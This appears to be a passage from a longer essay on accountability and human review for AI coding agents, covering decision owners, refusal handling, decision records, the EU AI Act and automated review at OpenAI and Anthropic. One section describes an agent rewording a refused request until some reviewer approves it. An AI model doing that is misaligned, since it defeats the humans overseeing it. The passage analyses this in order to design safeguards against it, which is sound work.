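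Thompson's remedy is to make named people responsible for the organisation's design. They watch for structural faults and fix them or recommend fixes, and if they fail to, everyone knows whom to hold responsible. They need both knowledge of the organisation and independence from it. These are hard to combine because people usually learn how an organisation works by spending years inside it and making friends there. Thompson admits it is ironic to solve the problem of many hands by adding more, though the new ones have more precise duties.

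He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to blame individuals, arguing that an account that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision-makers. One of the commission's chairs thought that naming people would have destroyed the commission. Software companies face a similar choice on a smaller scale. Engineers who expect punishment may leave facts out of the record, but investigators who name nobody may miss that one person keeps approving requests without reading them.

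*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues that philosophers are too quick to conclude that individual responsibility is missing in principle when people act together. In the export task, at least, the difficulty of assigning responsibility is mostly practical. An investigator who knew what each of the three reviewers had seen could apply Thompson's criteria to all of them.

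### Blaming the last person who clicked

Suppose an engineer on the reporting team approves the final pull request, which implements a design that three other people have already settled. When the files leak, he is the easiest person to blame because his name is beside the last approval.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern in accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

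At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators turned a fault into a partial meltdown by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had left a recurring blockage in the pipes unresolved for weeks. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software misclassified her, and the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove. Yet the police chief quickly suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Elish objects that the blame stopped with the operators, though she doesn't claim they did nothing wrong.

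She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. People blamed the manufacturer. The accidents became public only after nearly two years, when investigators had already traced the fault, and the technicians could not have known at the time that the machine had failed. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly where an accident gets immediate publicity and an operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it. An engineer who pressed "approve" appears to have had that chance.

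Elish studies how the public and the press assign blame, mostly in America, rather than who is legally liable. The handful of cases she chose show that blame can miss the people with the most control, but not how often this happens. A company can guard against this error by asking who could have prevented the harm before it looks up who approved last. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests four criteria for this: control over the action, knowledge of the risk or reason to foresee it, the capacity to prevent the harm, and formal duties.

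### Asking again after a refusal

When a command fails, a coding agent usually tries another way, and it may do the same when a person says no. If the infrastructure engineer refuses to let the reporting service read the whole storage area, the agent may reword its request, and the routing system may send the new version to his colleague. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

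If an agent can try a new reviewer after each refusal, having more reviewers makes it more likely that one of them approves a harmful request. If each reviewer mistakenly approves such a request 20% of the time, the formula for bystanders gives the agent a 36% chance of at least one approval with two reviewers, 49% with three and 67% with five. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. The chances would be lower if reviewers overlook the same things, and higher if the agent writes a more persuasive request each time. The calculation doesn't measure how often agents try new reviewers after a refusal.

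A refusal should therefore apply to the action, however the agent words its request. The system can store what the refused action would have affected and check each new request for a match. If it finds one, it sends the request to the person who refused, along with whatever has changed since. The first reviewer may have been wrong, so the requester can still appeal to the next person on the escalation path, who sees the refusal and the reason for it.

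If a codebase on GitHub requires reviews and a reviewer with write access (permission to change the code) requests changes, the pull request can't be merged until the same reviewer approves it, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. If two pull requests point to the same commit, or saved version of the code, rejecting one blocks both. However, an agent that edits a single line creates a different commit, so this rule probably won't block a reworded proposal. Administrators can merge without an approval. Main Branch, a newsletter about GitHub, reports that anyone with write access used to be able to dismiss a blocking review, and that a new setting lets a company choose who can.

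A reviewer's refusal must also block the agent's action. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while leaving the agent able to carry out the action.

### Settling conflicting answers

Suppose the product manager wants customers to be able to download their files for a year, the infrastructure engineer will host them for only 30 days, and a lawyer suggests 90. An agent that follows the latest message will change the download period each time somebody replies.

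To prevent this, the company gives each question one decision owner and records every other reply as advice, under the name of the person who gave it. The product manager owns the decision about the download period. She has to consider the lawyer's advice but may reject it, unless the company has given its lawyers a veto over personal data. Recording the advice separately also protects the lawyer, who shouldn't later appear in the log as one of three people who "approved" a one-year period.

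The infrastructure engineer keeps authority over the storage, so the product manager can choose only a retention period that the engineer is willing to support. If they can't agree, the question goes to the first manager with authority over both of them, who then becomes its decision owner. Until that manager answers, the agent uses the most cautious setting, which here is 30 days. Customers can make a new export if the system has deleted an old one.

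Since August 2025, GitHub's Copilot agent has acted only on pull request comments that mention it by name and come from someone with write access, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). This rule stops the agent from taking a passing remark as an instruction, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do when two people with write access give it opposite instructions.

### Someone who sees the whole task

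Each of the three decisions behind the export problem already had an owner, so clear ownership of each question would not have prevented it. The company also needs one person who reads the answers together before the feature reaches customers and who can hold the release.

That person needs a short summary. For the export task, one page could list the monthly cost, the number of stored files, how long each is kept, and how many people can open them. The agent would update the page after every answer and attach it to every later question. By Wednesday the product manager would have seen that 60 employees could open the files, and that her decision would raise the number of files from 20,000 to 200,000.

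The requester is the obvious whole-task reviewer for small tasks, since she knows what the feature is for. But a product manager who has promised exports by Friday lacks the independence that Thompson asks for. When a task involves personal data, or decisions in several domains that are hard to reverse, an engineering manager from outside her team would be a better choice. He would need perhaps half an hour per task, which is too long for every change to a button label. The arrangement rests on an experiment on AI agents and on Thompson's argument, so a company should check whether its own whole-task reviewers ever find any problems.

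### Separating the requester from the approver

Where a codebase requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count approval from the person who requested a Copilot pull request, so another reviewer has to approve it. Since 1 September 2026, that reviewer can be Copilot's automated reviewer, if administrators let its approval count toward the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is in public preview, is off by default, and can be limited to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests that bots open, including those from its own coding agent.

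GitHub's announcement of the approval option makes no exception for code that Copilot wrote. A company that turns it on should check whether one Copilot product can now give the only required approval for code another one wrote. If it can, the requester and the approver are still formally separate, but no second person has looked at the change. To keep a human check on the export feature, the company can leave the option off or allow it only for files such as documentation.

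Separation of duties has limits even between people. It prevents one person from acting alone, but two product managers can approve each other's storage requests without either understanding storage. The company still has to choose a second person who can judge the work.

### What a decision record must contain

Six months after the leak, an investigator will want to know what the infrastructure engineer knew when he said yes. A log entry that reads "storage approved, Monday 10:14" won't help. The record has to include:

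- the exact request, and the version of the evidence that the reviewer received and opened
- the requester, the decision owner, and the people consulted, with their advice
- the answer, the reason, any conditions and the time, with refusals kept alongside approvals
- what the agent then did, logged by a program outside the agent
- any later change to the facts behind the decision

For the export task, the central part might look like this:

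| | Storage | Shared service | Free accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision owner | Infrastructure engineer | Lead engineer | Product manager |
| Consulted | Nobody | Database team | Sales team |
| What the owner saw | 20,000 files a month, kept 30 days, $200 | Load test, volume with and without free accounts | Number of free accounts, effect on upgrades |
| Reason for the answer | Cost is within his limit | One team maintains exports and reports | Customers have asked for it |

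An investigator can compare the columns to find the important information each reviewer didn't see, though no system can list everything a reviewer missed. Only the infrastructure engineer saw how long the files would be kept, and nobody saw how many employees could open them.

GitHub's automatic release notes now name both Copilot and the person who asked it for a change, according to the company's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026). They don't show who answered Copilot's questions along the way.

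*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), which discusses academic peer review, argues against relying on exhaustive records of AI use. It recommends identifying the particular judgements that a person must understand, defend and take responsibility for. If the product manager can't explain why free accounts should have exports, an archive of her agent's activity won't make up for it. A company can still have software store the requests and evidence automatically, while the decision owner writes one sentence of reasons.

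### Owners who are accountable only on paper

A company could adopt all of these arrangements and still give the decisions to someone with no real control over them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who checks 300 of a loan-servicing agent's proposals a day, including proposals to freeze customers' accounts, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. The book applies Elish's term to such a reviewer and says a system that depends on him is designed for blame rather than control.

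The objection is right about that reviewer, and fatigue makes his position worse. Companies should still name owners, because without one it is hard to know where a question should go or who can stop the work. But an owner needs adequate information, time, authority and competence, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes. The owner must also be able to object without being penalised, according to Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*.

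A company can check each condition. It can divide the reviewer's available hours by the number of requests, try to open the evidence with the reviewer's own login, and look up what happened after the reviewer's last refusal. If the last engineer to refuse a release got a bad performance review, the next engineer can refuse only in theory.

A high approval rate is a reason to look more closely at a reviewer's work, for example with planted errors, but it doesn't prove neglect. Hvizdalova told ITPro that people who approve 99% of an agent's proposals are probably a rubber stamp, but if the agent is wrong once in 200 times, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%.

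If the company can't meet the conditions, responsibility should move to whoever could have changed them. A manager who sends one reviewer 300 proposals a day has more control over the quality of the reviews than the reviewer does.

Developers surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected AI-generated code to still need human review so that people remain formally accountable for it. The paper warns that it may become less clear who is really evaluating the code once AI tools write it, find its faults and propose fixes.

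### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act turns several of these conditions into legal duties, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so on paper a company can't comply by appointing someone who lacks the power to reject the system's output.

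The high-risk categories include certain uses of AI in recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of some regulated products. The EU has postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

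Most internal software work, such as an agent adding an export feature to a business application, falls outside these categories. The routing system itself may be an exception, because the employment category covers AI that allocates tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or evaluates their performance. A model that chooses reviewers by their past error rates might fall into this category, so a European company should take legal advice before building one. Looking up a name in an ownership file shouldn't raise the same problem.

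Data protection law applies to the export files regardless of the AI Act's rules on the agent. Article 5(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation makes the organisation that controls personal data responsible for complying with the regulation's principles and for being able to demonstrate that it complies. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a reviewer's approval doesn't transfer that accountability to the reviewer. If the 200,000 files leak, the company is accountable, whichever employee approved the last step. According to the book, no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviewed the agent's work.

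## Turning answers into rules and automated review

A few weeks after the lead engineer decides that exports will run inside the reporting service, another agent gets the task of letting customers schedule a weekly export. It faces the same choice between a new service and an existing one. If it can't find her decision, it will ask her again or decide on its own.

Her first answer can prevent this if the agent reads it before it needs to ask, or if a program checks the agent's work against it afterwards. Both take effort to set up, so they are mainly worth it for questions that recur.

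### From a reply to a standing rule

The lead engineer may have replied, "Put it in reporting, it's the same data and the same team." That is enough for the agent that asked. For later agents, the company has to record the answer with its reasons, state which cases it covers, put it where agents look, and have a program enforce it if possible.

The decision record already contains the reasons. Scope is harder, because people answer the case in front of them. The finance team also sends customers files, namely their invoices, and the lead engineer probably wasn't thinking of those. The agent can draft the scope and ask her to confirm it:

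> Applies to: files that customers request of their own records, once or on a schedule.
>
> Does not apply to: invoices, backups, data sent to other companies.
>
> Owner: lead engineer, reporting team.
>
> Reconsider if: exports exceed 5,000 a day, or another team takes over reports.

The rule needs a named owner because agents will follow it long after she has moved on to other work.

When Anthropic's Claude Code team reviewed its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every session, it found statements that were true only about 90% of the time. Cat Wu described the review at a conference this summer, according to the transcript in Simon Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). One statement told the model to always verify changes to the user interface, which was excessive when a user only wanted to replace one piece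 of text with another. The rule "Exports go in the reporting service" is probably too broad in the same way until it accounts for invoices.

Agents also have to be able to find the rule. Lopopolo reports that his team at OpenAI first put all its guidance into one large instruction file. The file left less room in the agent's context for the task, went out of date quickly, and was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, plans and specifications in the codebase. Programs check the folder's structure and links, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

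Chat tools can store answers too. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the messaging service Slack, remembers preferences that people state in a channel and applies them for the whole team. Wu gives the example of telling it to investigate outages but not warnings. This is convenient, but one person's remark can become the whole team's rule before anyone asks whether that person had the authority to set it. It seems safer to keep decisions such as the lead engineer's in a file that people review.

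### From decision record to automated test

Software architects call automated checks on a system's structure fitness functions. Van Heesch and colleagues credit the idea to Ford and co-authors and compare these checks to unit tests, which test small pieces of code. For the export decision, a simplified version might look like this:

```
# Decision 14: exports run inside the reporting service
for file in source_files:
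    if file.uses("export_writer") and not file.is_in("/services/reports/"):
        fail(file, "Exports run inside the reporting service (decision 14). "
                   "Move this code to /services/reports/. If this case is "
                   "outside the decision's scope, ask the lead engineer.")
```

Here `export_writer` is the library that turns customer records into a file. If the second agent builds a new service for weekly exports, the test fails before the code is merged, and the agent can read how to fix the problem in the error message. Lopopolo's team writes its error messages this way. With the test in place, the lead engineer gets a question only when an agent thinks it has found an exception.

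The test won't catch an agent that writes its own export code instead of using the library. *ContextCov* (2026), a tool that turns agents' instruction files into executable checks, blocks changes that break an exact rule, such as which parts of the code may depend on which. When a rule depends on what a piece of code is for, a model checks it and the tool only issues a warning, because the model may be wrong. A similar check could warn that a new service appears to produce customer exports, and the agent could then ask.

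The lead engineer's condition for reconsidering the decision needs a separate check. A program can count exports and send her a question when they pass 5,000 a day. In the export task, this happens soon after free accounts get the feature. Without the counter, the test would keep enforcing the decision past the point where she had said it should be reconsidered.

Before relying on the test, someone should break the rule on purpose to confirm that the test fails. They should also run it on the existing code, which may already contain violations. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* suggests treating a rule that the code still breaks as a record of the intended design and the repairs still needed. The company can list the old violations as exceptions and block new ones. It should repair the old ones fairly soon, since Lopopolo found that agents copy the codebase's existing patterns,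 including bad ones.

Tests like this seem uncommon. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a study of 395 developers in which architecture documents were mostly incomplete and outdated, and teams seldom checked the code against them, let alone automatically.

### Which answers a program can check

A program can check whether the system still matches an answer. It usually can't tell whether the answer is still right.

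| | A program can check that | People still have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure | Storage is encrypted, files disappear after 30 days, and the bill stays below a limit | Whether exports are worth $2,000 a month |
| Product | Free accounts can export, and a file contains only that customer's records | Whether free accounts should have exports, given what customers want and competitors offer |
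| Architecture | Only the reporting service produces exports | Whether it is still the right place after volumes or teams change |

Infrastructure answers are the easiest to turn into checks because many of them are limits that a program can compare with a setting or a bill. Architecture answers work well as checks when they concern which code may depend on which. Product answers are the hardest to reuse. A test can confirm that free accounts have exports, but it doesn't help an agent determine whether they also get *scheduled* exports, which cost more and might be a reason to upgrade.

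*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) tested models on 980 decision records from 109 open-source codebases. One model looked for code that broke a recorded decision, and three others checked its reasoning. The models were accurate for explicit decisions whose effects are visible in the code, and less accurate for decisions that depended on deployment settings or knowledge of the organisation. This suggests running infrastructure checks where a program can read the production settings directly, instead of asking a model to infer them from the code.

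Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, reaches a similar conclusion in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026). She finds that conventional programs reliably catch structural problems, such as duplicated code, but that neither they nor models reliably catch misunderstood instructions or unnecessary features. She is least satisfied with checks on what the software does, because teams put too much faith in tests that agents wrote. An agent that misunderstood who gets exports will probably write a test with the same mistake. The product manager should therefore supply at least one example, such as "a customer on a free account clicks Export and receives a file".

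### OpenAI's agent-written product

Lopopolo's team took this approach much further. It started with an empty codebase in late August 2025 and allowed no code written by hand. Five months later, Codex had produced about a million lines, including tests, documentation and the checks themselves. Three engineers directed Codex at first, and the team later grew to seven. They and their agents had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, and a few outsiders were testing it. Lopopolo estimates the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

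On these figures, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 new lines a day, so people could hardly have reviewed everything closely. Instead, Codex reviewed its own changes, requested reviews from other agents and responded to comments, repeating this until the agent reviewers approved the changes. People could review a pull request but didn't have to. Codex often merged its own work and, in the most automated form of the process, called on a person only when a decision required judgement. Lopopolo doesn't report how often that happened or how reliably the agents recognised such decisions.

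The team made up for this with strict rules about structure. Within each business area, code could depend on other code in only one direction through a fixed series of layers, and automated checks rejected anything else. Within those rules, agents could largely choose how to write the code. When people commented on a pull request or users reported a bug, the team updated the documentation, and if that wasn't enough, it wrote a check. In a later conference talk, Lopopolo described setting aside one day a week to turn recurring review complaints into documents, checks and specialised reviewer agents. The agent that wrote the code could defer or reject a reviewer's comment, because trying to satisfy every comment overwhelmed it with details.

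Even with the rules in place, the engineers for a time spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. They then wrote down the principles they had been applying and had agents scan for deviations and propose small repairs. A person could review most of these repairs in under a minute.

Lopopolo says the agents' ability to build a feature from start to finish depends heavily on that codebase's structure and tools, and warns against assuming that it will generalise without a similar investment. The team also does not know how well the structure of an entirely agent-written system will hold up over years. It let most changes through with few blocking checks because corrections took little effort and waiting held up work. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible where agents produce less. It would also be risky in a payment system, where a mistake may be expensive even if an agent can correct the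 code quickly.

The product was also new and internal, so the team had no old code to adapt. In *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (2026), Böckeler doubts that the method is always worth applying to an older codebase, and compares it to running an analysis tool for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts. She also points out that OpenAI has an interest in the result and that the account lacks verification of what the software does. Lopopolo describes agents that operate the application and record a bug before and after fixing it, but he gives no defect rates. The figures, all OpenAI's own, show that a small team can produce a working product this way, but they don't show how good the code is.

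### How the Claude Code team extended automated review

The team behind Claude Code, which outside customers use, describes a more gradual approach. According to Wu and her colleague Thariq Shihipar, critical areas such as the system prompt have code owners who must approve every change. Owners also review all changes to the core of the product by hand, which fits Fung's account of keeping people where their expertise counts. An automated reviewer reads every pull request and is now the only reviewer for some changes to the product's outer layers.

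Getting there took more than six months. At first, people reviewed everything. The team dropped human review for particular files once the automated reviewer was, in Wu's words, "catching 100% of the issues there". When a pull request causes an incident, the team changes the automated reviewer to catch the fault and adds the pull request to a set of test cases. The team runs later versions of the reviewer on the whole set, and tests each new model the same way before adopting it.

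The conference's summary of the talk, *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* (Wu, Shihipar and Willison, 2026), presents the 100% figure as a reason to trust the reviewer in one area, not as a claim that it detects every possible defect. The team can count only the issues that somebody found, and Wu didn't say how many there were. If a reviewer catches all of 30 known issues, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%. After 300 issues without a miss, the upper limit falls to about 1%. The account is also self-reported, and Anthropic sells the reviewer.

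### What automated reviewers catch and miss

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, in a retrospective analysis, the company's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before release if it had read every change. That is a substantial gain, since these bugs had got past the checks in place at the time. But the figure is self-reported, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

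Evidence from individual cases is mixed. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a production service. The automated reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

In March 2026, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept losing the reasons for its earlier actions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the change had passed several human and automated reviews as well as automated tests. When Anthropic later ran the automated reviewer on the same code with access to the related codebases, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. A reviewer's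 success may therefore depend on both the model and the code it can access.

A reviewing model may also share the errors of the model that wrote the code. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes and a reviewer normally catches 80% of them, so two get through. If five of the ten come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the reviewer misses those five and one of the others, so six get through. A second reviewer built on the same model may add little. A different model, a conventional test or a person is more likely to catch the shared mistakes, although a test that the first agent wrote could repeat them.

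### Old answers and lost practice

An old answer can do harm even when an agent follows it correctly. If the company records the infrastructure engineer's approval of storage for paying customers as "export storage is approved", a later agent may rely on it for free accounts too. OpenAI's document-checking agent might not catch this, because the document and the code could still agree after the facts behind the decision had changed. A standing answer therefore needs checking against current facts each time an agent reuses it, just as a delayed approval does.

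Standing rules can also add to reviewers' loss of skill. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared losing the skills they need to supervise Claude. One interviewee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude, and a senior engineer said junior colleagues came to them less often. If the lead engineer's rules settle every ordinary question, she will see only the unusual ones, and her successor may have had little practice with either kind.

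### When to extend automation and when to withdraw it

A company should hand over a narrow class of questions at a time, such as "creating encrypted storage in the test environment for under $50 a month". The class is a good candidate if:

- the question comes up often and reviewers consistently give the same answer
- the program can read every fact on which the answer depends
- a wrong answer would affect little and be easy to undo
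- a named owner can change the rule or switch it off

The second condition excludes most product questions, and the third excludes deleting customers' files however often people have approved it.

The program should first run alongside the reviewers without acting on its answers. If it agrees with them in 300 cases in a row, its true rate of disagreement is probably below about 1%. The reviewers may also be wrong, so someone should look closely at a few cases where the program and the reviewers agreed.

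After the handover, people should keep reviewing a random sample, and should give their own answers before they see the program's. A small sample can reveal a breakdown quickly, but takes much longer to reveal a slow decline. Suppose the program settles 400 questions a month and people review 5% of them, or 20. If it starts getting 10% wrong, there is an 88% chance that a month's sample includes at least one error. If it gets 2% wrong, the chance is 33% after one month and 70% after three.

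Reversal rates provide a second measure. They are the share of decisions that people later undo, and the company should calculate them separately for each area. In this invented example, the overall rate looks fine:

| Area | Automated approvals | Later reversed | Reversal rate | Rate when people decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage in the test environment | 400 | 4 | 1% | 1% |
| Access rules | 25 | 5 | 20% | 4% |
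| Both | 425 | 9 | 2% | |

The company should return decisions about access rules to people and keep storage decisions automated. A low reversal rate can also mean that nobody is checking the decisions, so the company needs the sample as well. Böckeler raises the same doubt about checks that never fail, since the code may be good or the check may not work. Deliberately adding a violation every few months would show whether the check works.

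The owner should decide in advance what error rate or single serious mistake will end the automation. A change of model, a new law or a reorganisation is a reason to suspend it until the program passes the saved test cases again and the owner confirms that the rule still applies.

Withdrawing automation sends questions back to people who may no longer have time for them. Suppose a reviewer can answer six questions an hour and receives four, while a program settles another two. If the company switches the program off, she will receive all six and her queue will grow without limit, so the company would have to pause some agents at the same time. She will also have to answer kinds of questions she may not have seen for months, so she should help review the monthly sample.
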